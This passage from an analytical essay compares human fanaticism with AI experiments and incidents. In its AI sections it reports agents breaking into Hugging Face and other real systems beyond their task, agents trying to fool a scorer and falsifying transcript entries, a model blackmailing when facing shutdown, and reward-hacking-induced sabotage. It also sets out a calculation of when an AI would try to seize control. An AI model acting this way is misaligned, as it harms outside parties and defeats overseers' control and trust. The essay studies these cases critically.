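If this is right, attacking a radical government from outside may strengthen it unless the attack succeeds. Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 seems to have strengthened the Iranian government. Levitsky and Way discuss Iran alongside Cuba in a chapter on radicalism and durability, though Iran never developed all three defences.

A political scientist's review, also called *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), points out a gap in the theory. Only six of the 20 regimes developed all three defences, and five of the six were unquestionably communist. Levitsky and Way excluded most of Eastern Europe's communist governments because they considered them to be under foreign control. Those governments also lasted for decades and mostly had the same defences, although few came from a revolution at home. The way communist parties organize power may therefore explain part of what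 Levitsky and Way attribute to revolutionary conflict.

A regime can last a long time and still become more moderate. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it abandoned collective farming and most of Mao's other economic policies. Levitsky and Way measured how long the same regime ruled, so their result is compatible with a return to more moderate policy. It is mainly evidence against the hope that radical regimes soon collapse by themselves.

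Rulers may also avoid moderation because it can threaten their hold on power. George Anderson, reviewing the book, recalls that Mikhail Gorbachev hoped to fix the Soviet Union's political and economic weaknesses in the 1980s, but his reforms unintentionally undermined the Communist Party and brought down the state it had ruled for seventy years.

### What can work while the leader stays in control?

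Fear among a leader's colleagues can end extreme policies only if they can act together against him. Robespierre's colleagues could, because they met every day in an assembly that had the legal power to arrest him. Stalin's colleagues had at least as much to fear. Khrushchev later said that 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the party's Central Committee elected in 1934 had been arrested and shot. But the secret police answered to Stalin, and nobody could safely ask a colleague to help oppose him. While a leader keeps full control, fear usually makes his subordinates more extreme, as it did among Chinese officials in 1958.

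After Stalin died, the fear that had kept his lieutenants obedient gave them a reason to moderate, because all of them were safer if losing a political fight was not fatal. Within months they freed more than a million prisoners. They shot Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, but Khrushchev let his other rivals live after defeating them in 1957, and the colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 gave him a pension.

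Whether a regime moderates after its leader dies depends on who replaces him. Lenin's death in 1924 helped Stalin take power, and North Korea's government remained extremely repressive after Kim Il-sung died in 1994.

Exhaustion and evidence of failure are the only internal causes that have clearly moderated a regime while its leader remained in charge, and both work by changing the leader's mind. Lenin retreated because the revolts convinced him that he might lose power, and Mao retreated when he finally believed the reports of famine. The leader must still want something that the policy is destroying, and someone must be able to tell him that the policy is destroying it. A threat from a foreign army can have a similar effect, as Khomeini's ceasefire shows. But a leader who changes course by choice can usually change back, as Mao did in 1966.

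### Changing the minds of individuals

Argument has an equally uncertain effect on individual extremists. Governments and charities have spent years trying to discredit extremist propaganda, often through respected members of the same community, but Bélanger notes that for about two decades they had no data showing that this worked. He and his colleagues tested messages meant to dissuade American Muslims from joining the Islamic State. The messages increased support for the group among participants at greater risk of ideological obsession. The researchers found the same pattern among environmentalists and supporters of Black Lives Matter, the Republican Party and the anti-abortion movement.

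Bélanger attributes this to reactance, the tendency to cling to a choice more firmly when someone seems to be taking it away. To make the messages less threatening, the researchers had some participants express their core values first, an exercise called self-affirmation. The counter-messages could then reduce support for violence.

Governments that judge their campaigns only by the average effect could miss an increase in support for violence among the most dangerous viewers. In an invented example, a video lowers that support by 0.1 points among 95 ordinary viewers and raises it by 0.5 points among five obsessive ones. Average support falls by 0.07 points, so the campaign looks successful.

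The experiments measured what people said they supported shortly after reading a message, so they don't show that self-affirmation would keep anyone out of a militant group or that its effect would last. But they do suggest that people can accept criticism of a cause more easily when their self-respect doesn't depend on rejecting it. The Thermidorians' story about Robespierre may have helped deputies similarly, by letting them abandon the Terror while still thinking of themselves as good republicans.

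Another approach is to strengthen the rest of a person's life and leave the obsession alone. Bélanger and his colleagues asked people with an obsessive passion for an activity to plan a daily routine that also served other goals. Someone obsessed with exercise, for instance, might exercise with friends. Participants followed their plans for seven days. Two weeks later they were less obsessive and felt more in control of their lives, apparently because more of their psychological needs were being met.

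The theory of motivational imbalance predicts this result, but the study concerned hobbies, and Bélanger presents it only as a proof of concept for preventing extremism. Unlike a keen runner, who has little reason to refuse company, a militant may regard time with old friends as a betrayal.

The effect of taking up a new goal probably also depends on the kind of goal. A runner who starts training with friends becomes less dependent on running itself for satisfaction, but an activist who makes all his new friends inside a radical movement could become more dependent on the movement. A job, a family or friendships that he could keep if he left would probably help him more.

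## Experiments on whether AI systems become extreme

Researchers can restart a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce replies, from the same state as often as they like and change one thing at a time. This is something like rerunning an extremist's life to find out what would have happened if he had met different people, which nobody can do.

Researchers have changed what a model reads in conversation, which other models it interacts with, and how it is trained. Training alters a model's parameters, so it can change how the model behaves in every conversation. A conversation does not alter the parameters, so the next one starts from the same state unless someone feeds in notes from the old one. Experiments that only change the text a model reads are therefore weak evidence about whether it has lasting values, including fanatical ones.

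### Conversations with a zealot

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, talk to each other. One copy played a character based on a real respondent to an American opinion survey. The 3,309 characters included a 34-year-old part-time secretary who lives in a large city, is slightly conservative and describes herself as very happy. The researchers instructed the other copy, the influencer, to make the character's beliefs more extreme.

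The influencer first found a belief that mattered to the character, such as that spending time outdoors is good for people. The character also picked the belief it cared about least from a list of ten that included "Violets are more appealing than roses". The influencer then promoted one of these two beliefs in each 30-turn conversation. In control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war for the belief.

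On all six measures, the influencer's pressure produced more extreme answers than neutral discussion did, and the effects were larger for beliefs that already mattered to the character. Part of this gap between beliefs was present at the start of the conversations, which is odd, because subtracting the controls should have removed any earlier difference. The gap then grew as the conversations went on. Closely related beliefs also became more extreme, while unimportant ones changed much less. Seckin and colleagues compared several tactics, including flattery, emotional support and criticism of opponents, and none worked best on every measure.

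The paper mostly shows the effects in graphs, without giving their sizes. It describes the rise in support for violent protest over an unimportant belief as small, and this rise appeared only after about ten turns. The results for money and time are also harder to interpret, because the influencer's instructions set its own spending on the belief at 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month, while the neutral partner's set both at zero. If the influencer mentioned these figures, the character may have just repeated them.

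It is hard to interpret a character's growing willingness to go to war over violets. The language model may just be continuing a story about someone who has found a cause, and a heated conversation makes a heated reply more likely. Role-playing would explain the spread to related beliefs just as well as a change of conviction would, since a well-played character is consistent. By the end of the conversations about important beliefs, the model dropped the role in 6–8% of its answers and replied that an AI has no feelings, time or money. Excluding these answers did not change the overall pattern, and another small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

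The practical risk is that someone could persuade an AI system representing a particular person to make extreme commitments on that person's behalf. But the experiment does not show that Llama has convictions of its own, or that the much larger models of 2026 would respond the same way. The researchers also did not argue with the characters afterwards to see whether they would keep their new views.

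### Five extremists among 104 agents

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put extremists into simulated populations of 104 agents, each a language model playing a person. The extremists were agents whose instructions fixed their opinions in advance. In an election scenario, for example, the instructions gave an extremist the highest possible score for supporting an outsider candidate and for spreading unverified claims of fraud, and told it to recruit others loudly. The study therefore shows how ordinary agents respond to an extremist but not how an agent becomes one.

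Each agent had links to its six nearest neighbours on a ring, and the researchers rewired about a fifth of the links at random to create some shortcuts. Ordinary agents rated their opinions from 1 to 7, received messages, wrote diary entries and rated their opinions again, for up to five rounds. In the election scenario, five extremists moved the ordinary agents toward their own positions by the following average amounts:

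| Model playing the agents | Shift after one round | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

The Claude agents moved almost as far as the others in the first round and then mostly moved back. Chen and colleagues do not identify what caused the recovery, but they found no refusals or disclaimers in the transcripts, so safety filters do not seem to explain it. The recovery shows that an early shift toward an extreme need not last, even while the extremists keep talking.

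In a scenario about a financial crisis, the opinions of the other 103 agents shifted by an average of 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when there was one extremist. The shift was 2.80 points with five extremists and 2.76 with ten. These shifts are suspiciously large, and if the extremists were causing them, one would expect ten to have a greater effect than one. Perhaps opinions had little room to shift further, since the average was already about 6.4 out of 7 with a single extremist. But the agents might also have become alarmed without any extremists, because the scenario itself described mortgage defaults and hidden losses at banks, and each agent's diary became part of what it read in the next round. Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out because they compared the final opinions only with those the agents gave before interacting.

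They also varied where the extremists stood in the network, using a scenario about an epidemic. When agents who had received the message always kept passing it on, placement hardly mattered. Random, central and clustered extremists all moved the others by 3.0 to 3.1 points. When the message spread by chance and agents could stop passing it on, extremists in the best-connected positions moved the others by 3.6 points, compared with 3.1 for random placement. Every test used the same network, so the study does not show whether a population with more or fewer shortcuts would have resisted better. In the simulation by Centola, Willer and Macy, the number of shortcuts helped determine whether a few fanatics could spread their rule.

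Chen and colleagues did run a proper control without extremists for one task, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists and 83.0% with extremists who nearly always defected.

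Much of this 12.4-point fall does not reflect any spread of extremism. Five defectors among 104 players lower the average by about 4.6 points through their own moves. If each ordinary agent cooperates with an extremist once and then stops, as several did in the paper's examples, the average falls by roughly another 3.6 points. The remaining four points or so suggest that ordinary agents also became a little less cooperative with one another. Refusing to cooperate with someone who always cheats is prudent, so this result is better evidence of damaged trust than of fanaticism.

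### Keeping two goals in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) came closer to testing for motivational imbalance because they gave models more than one goal. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in several simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps in each. In one, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random disturbances, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. Both models mostly succeeded at this.

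With two such quantities, both models often started well and then pushed one quantity far past its target, even though they were shown their score after every step and it fell when they overshot. One model began to consume more at each step than at the step before.

Another simulation offered two goods with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to gather some of each. Again, both models often ended up gathering only one. Their stated objective rewarded balance, so adding diminishing returns to an objective is evidently not enough if the system does not reliably act on it. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results considerably, and some runs stayed balanced to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not say how often each kind of failure occurred, so it is hard to tell how strong the tendency is.

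*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a fuller account of the tests by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that models usually did not recover once they had lost their balance. The researchers suspect that training may have left the models with a bias toward maximizing one thing. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, which they call self-imitation. By the sixtieth step, much of what the model reads is a record of its own moves. If it has happened to favour one good for a while, the easiest way to continue the text is to favour it again. A model stuck in this pattern would look single-minded without valuing any goal above the rest. Hiding the record would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a real bias toward one goal should persist without it.

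A long conversation might also change a model's internal activity. Pihlakas and colleagues cite research by Christina Lu and others, who found a pattern of activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to the role of a helpful assistant. Models tended to drift out of that role when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on how they work, and the drift predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Keeping the activity within a fixed range made the models more stable.

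AI systems can also fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to maximizing. In Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, models ran a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, sometimes because it misread a delivery schedule.

### Harm in the service of an assigned goal

An AI system might do harm in pursuit of a goal because it does not recognize the harm, or because it gives the goal priority. *ManagerBench* (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations. It gave models choices in which the option that best served an operational goal also did harm, and many models chose the harmful option. Yet when asked which of two options was more harmful, the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave ratings close to those of human judges, so the failure seems to lie in their priorities.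 In people, goal shielding makes the competing goal harder to bring to mind, whereas these models could judge harm when asked. But a question about harm is itself a reminder of harm, so the ratings do not show that the models considered harm when choosing.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in simulated economic settings. The pressure to break a safety rule came from a user's request, other parties, or the agent's own pursuit of a performance objective. Rates of rule-breaking ranged from 8.5% to 40.6% across the models. These rates combine the three kinds of pressure, so they do not show how much rule-breaking came from pursuing the objective.

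Repeated failure may make misconduct more likely. Pihlakas and colleagues quote a study in which Nicholas Sofroniew and other researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to desperation. These patterns helped cause the model to cheat after repeatedly failing software tests, and to blackmail someone in a scenario where it faced being shut down. This vaguely resembles the finding that people turn to extreme means when ordinary ones seem unavailable, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

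In all these tests, the goal came from a prompt. Models may act very differently on a value they learned in training.

### How early training affects later values

How training creates values is easier to see in a system that has no human characters to imitate. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it carried a penalty of 0.1. Some agents learned to find only one target, while others went on to a second stage of training with a new target.

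Brown and Young then put pairs of objects into mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs and tested 298 agents in all. The agents' preferences were orderly enough that a single score for each object predicted which one they preferred in about 90% of the clear-cut comparisons not used to set the scores.

Preferences from the first stage often lasted. An agent that had learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still went for blue or diamond-shaped objects. When both targets were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent ended up with only a weak preference for the new shape.

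A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model shows why. Suppose each stage of training continues until the agent values the target at 10, and splits the added value equally between the target's colour and its shape. An agent that learns to find red diamonds ends up valuing red at 5 and diamonds at 5. It therefore already values a red cross at 5, so the second stage adds only 5 more, with 2.5 going to red and 2.5 to crosses.

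| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent's old value for red already earns it part of the reward, so it has less to learn about crosses. If the two targets have nothing in common, the old values persist but do not interfere with new learning. The order of training therefore matters only when the targets share a feature, and Brown and Young found the same in their agents. The overall effect of order was small. Their full model predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3% for one that ignored the first stage altogether.

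Early values therefore made it harder for some new ones to form, but did not dominate. Most agents with two targets ended up with several preferences, and those trained on more varied features pursued more kinds of object, which is nearly the opposite of fanaticism. But the training never required an agent to give up some of one good for another, so no agent had a chance to learn balance or lose it.

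These preferences came from training, not from a prompt, so the study is better evidence about learned values than the role-playing experiments are. But the networks had only 4.8 million parameters, about a 1,700th as many as the small Llama model, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Developers also train language models in several stages, and nobody knows yet whether the mechanism carries over to them. If it does, a model that had already learned to please people might learn less honesty from later training, because pleasing people would already earn much of the reward.

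### Training that rewards cheating

Training a model to behave badly in one kind of task can make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, Nature, 2026) trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The model did not become malicious in this way when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

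MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from rewarding a model for cheating, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used in training, where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Further safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misconduct, although it still learned to cheat.

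The same reward for the same acts thus had very different effects depending on how the instructions described the acts. A model apparently learns something general about the character it is playing when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. This makes values harder to distinguish from role-play, since training can turn a role into the model's usual behaviour.

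Neither experiment produced a model devoted to a single value. The misconduct was broad and rather aimless, more like playing a villain than serving a cause. Betley and colleagues trained their model on one narrow kind of example, which may make it a poor guide to systems trained on thousands of different tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues used more realistic tasks, but they first gave their model knowledge of how to cheat.

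## AI agents that pursued a test score in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had planned to study group behaviour, so there was no control group of the kind researchers can include in simulated societies. But the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which human conspirators rarely do.

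*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### What the agents wanted

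In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted their answers and finished. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying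 to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model identify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
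| Gaining credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for around 60 of the 100. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

### Crossing limits they recognized

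The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One acknowledged the limit and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It used the lack of a permitted method as an excuse to use a forbidden one, and the conduct of other agents as a second excuse, although they had no more authority than it did. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

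Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, though they give no count of objections. They describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had also found the first working Hugging Face credentials. The agents could evidently restrain one another, but in this case they stopped a polite email while the break-in continued.

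Agents almost never considered asking a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting someone, and none did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach a person, but did not try to find a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board, treating the group causing the problem as the authority that should deal with it.

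### Roles, rules and sacrifice

The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to the newcomer.

The agents also developed rules that let an agent own a piece of shared work, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case an owner stopped responding, so a teammate looked up how others had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work as well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent.

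Some experiments required an agent to risk or end its own run so that the others could learn something. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen their flag and supposedly could no longer pass. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise, telling it that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against taking part but that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators could not confirm that it went ahead, but other agents did end their runs this way.

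These sacrifices are not very impressive, because an agent could make them while caring little about the others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, it would give up 0.02 passes and the others would gain three. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that valued another agent's pass a hundredth as much as its own would volunteer. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments made a similar calculation and called off its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

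### Claude's incidents without a group

A single agent can also be reckless in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In each run, one copy of a model was working alone.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way only about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term "recklessness" for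 the tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Momentum seems to be part of why Mythos 5 kept going. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful acts and added a reminder of which systems the task covered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

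Other Claude models were willing to give up. One lost access to its assigned target and went on to attack a stranger's system. When Anthropic replayed that run with an option to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering the loss. When the replay started later, after the model had debated at length whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task during the original incident, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, which a zealot would be unlikely to do, though it also broke into other people's systems during the run.

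### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded both, along with the question of how training had produced the behaviour. Most of the agents on the board stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, so nobody knows whether the group would have become more extreme or stopped on its own.

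OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report gives many quotations in paraphrase. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting the report.

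The volume of material was a bigger difficulty, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the examples it chose may make the agents look better intentioned or better organized than they were. It could also have missed objections. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

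The transcripts also cover only agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, but any that never found the board had no chance to refuse.

Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent acted. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's written statements that it thought its targets were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Claims about the motives of agents that wrote about helping "the collective" require the same caution.

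### Was this a zealous group?

Like members of a zealous movement, the agents on the board put a shared aim above limits they recognized, deferred to the group and asked one another for sacrifices. But they lacked most of the features that Katsafanas attributes to fanatics. They treated the score as a matter for calculation, and there is no sign that they felt threatened by agents that did not share their aim. They used "poisoned" to describe a practical handicap rather than impurity, and the leading coordinator was poisoned itself. The report describes quarrels over shared work, but no expulsions or tests of loyalty. The coordinator also seemed to lose interest in the attack when it did not get the result it wanted, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

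Motivational imbalance is a closer match because one goal overrode the others. But the agents often stated the limit they were about to cross, which doesn't look like goal shielding.

The evidence better supports ordinary fixation on a task, produced by reward. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that cheating had become more common over time. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and earned reward for doing so. Improvised communication between agents had also earned reward, and its more serious forms rose sharply during training. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, giving models the instructions and software that its customers use reduced their tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level, which should be harder to do if the tendency came from a deeply held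 commitment.

Agents gave up their runs for other agents, which trying to pass their own tests does not explain. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to the board.

The agents may also have been imitating people. Their training text includes plenty of hacker forums, online games and stories of heroic sacrifice. One agent asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. Once the board was full of such talk, a language model would have tended to continue in the same style. Wijk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

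One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that imitating human writing is not enough to explain the agents' behavior. In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, models could find a board where other agents had left notes about an attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek reward by cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 had presumably learned from much the same human writing, so the difference probably came from the training to seek reward. Human writing may still have supplied the roles and the language. The simulation was much simpler than the real incident, and its board held notes rather than hundreds of active agents, so it is weak evidence of how much peer pressure added.

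Further experiments could better separate the explanations. If researchers told the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, agents that wanted only to pass would submit their flags and leave, while agents devoted to the group would stay to help. Rewriting the messages in dry language, with the same information, should reduce recruitment if the agents were mainly playing along with a dramatic story. Testing versions of the model from before and after the training that rewarded cheating could show when the willingness to attack appeared. If researchers added an agent that argued for stopping and the others turned on it, the comparison with fanatics would be much stronger. OpenAI has deactivated the model that led the attack and closed it even to its own researchers, so for now these experiments would have to use a different model.

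## Which radicalizing conditions could arise in AI training and use

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a test score for a few days. A system that pursued a single value in every situation, for as long as it ran, would be much more like a fanatic. AI researchers disagree about whether training is likely to produce such a system, and human behavior offers some support for both views.

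### The case for expecting many values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory to explain how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a "shard" of value for friendship. It influences decisions when friends are involved but has little effect when the person is filling in a tax return.

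The argument from people to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn many of their values through rewards that strengthen particular thoughts in particular situations.
2. This kind of learning gives nearly everyone many values, and people rarely maximize any of them.
3. AI training works in much the same way.
4. Trained AI systems will therefore probably have many values too, and will rarely maximize one.

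In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Pope defends the comparison between brains and AI systems. The brain learns mostly by predicting what the senses will detect next, and rewards direct the abilities that result. Language models likewise learn mostly by predicting text, and then receive a smaller amount of training with reward. Pope adds that a model trained to predict text doesn't normally have accurate prediction as its goal.

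Pope also thinks the best way to give AI values like people's is to copy how people acquire them. Similarly, if you want to copy a painting but don't know which of its features matter, a photograph will match the colours more exactly, but repainting it may also reproduce the texture and smell of the paint.

The comparison has weakened since that interview because developers now train models far more with rewards, much of it on tasks that a program can score. A child gets rewards from food, play, friends and praise, while an agent in a hacking test may get them only from passing. Brown and Young's small agents pursued more kinds of object when their training was more varied, so the range of rewards probably matters as much as the learning process.

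### The case for expecting extremes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion. In the essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shape it in detail. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, gives a more mechanical version of the argument:

1. A very capable AI will search far more options than people can foresee.
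2. The option that scores highest on its goal will usually be an extreme one.
3. Anything people care about that the goal leaves out is likely to be sacrificed along the way.
4. Human values are too complex for anyone to write down or teach in full without great difficulty.
5. A very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal will therefore tend to produce an extreme outcome that people would hate.

Giving an AI a modest target does not obviously stop it from going to extremes. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets full credit for putting four buckets of water in a cauldron and no extra credit for adding more. It might still build helpers and keep pouring until the room flooded, because each precaution would raise the chance that the cauldron stayed full, perhaps from 99.9% to 99.99%. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build small machines that build larger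 ones, and each further ban leaves some other extreme plan with the highest score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even with a perfectly written goal, a model's behaviour will always differ somewhat from what the goal requires, because the model has a finite size, learns from limited data and never finds the best solution. They say strong optimization could turn these differences into behaviour opposed to what the developer wanted. Because nobody can tell in advance when this would begin, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

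The errors are certain to occur, but we don't know what they will lead to. A program that mislabels one beetle photograph in a thousand also falls slightly short of its goal. Shard theorists add that people don't treat their values as scores to maximize. Someone who loves her garden wants the roses to grow, and has no reason to look for a drug that would make her see roses everywhere. If an AI's values worked like hers, a small flaw in them might do little harm. Yudkowsky's argument applies best to a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, and the July agents did search for ways to satisfy an imagined scorer.

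### How much optimization and power would it take?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. He explains that two slightly different goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life, and to different ones only when an agent searches a much larger range of possibilities. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. Alexander jokes that, taken to its limit, utilitarian morality would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would fill it with people singing hymns in giant jewelled cubes. Carlsmith thinks defenders of the argument need to say much more about when and why such goals diverge.

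Carlsmith notes that the argument, as usually stated, sets no minimum difference between two sets of values, so it seems to condemn most people as well as AI systems. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Even your own values could become dangerous to you after you read a moving book. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But anyone who rejects the conclusion for people has to explain why it still holds for an AI trained to be kind in familiar situations.

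The test is also extremely demanding. It concerns what would happen if an agent made its values perfectly consistent, took control of everything and rearranged all matter to suit them. No dictator has had that much power, so we cannot tell from history whether ordinary human values would pass.

An AI with less power would have to consider whether people could stop it. Suppose it rates a future in which it has seized control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation with people at 90. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it rates cooperation at 10, a chance above 10% is enough. If its chance of success were above 99%, it would have a reason to try even if it rated cooperation at 99, unless it also objected to what it would have to do. A slightly wrong goal is therefore far more dangerous once nobody can stop the system, which might behave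 well for years before then.

### What human fanatics add

Learning from many kinds of reward doesn't always keep a person's values in balance. Most fanatics grew up with family, friends and ordinary pleasures, but one value still came to override the rest. Pope and Turner's argument depends only on such cases being rare.

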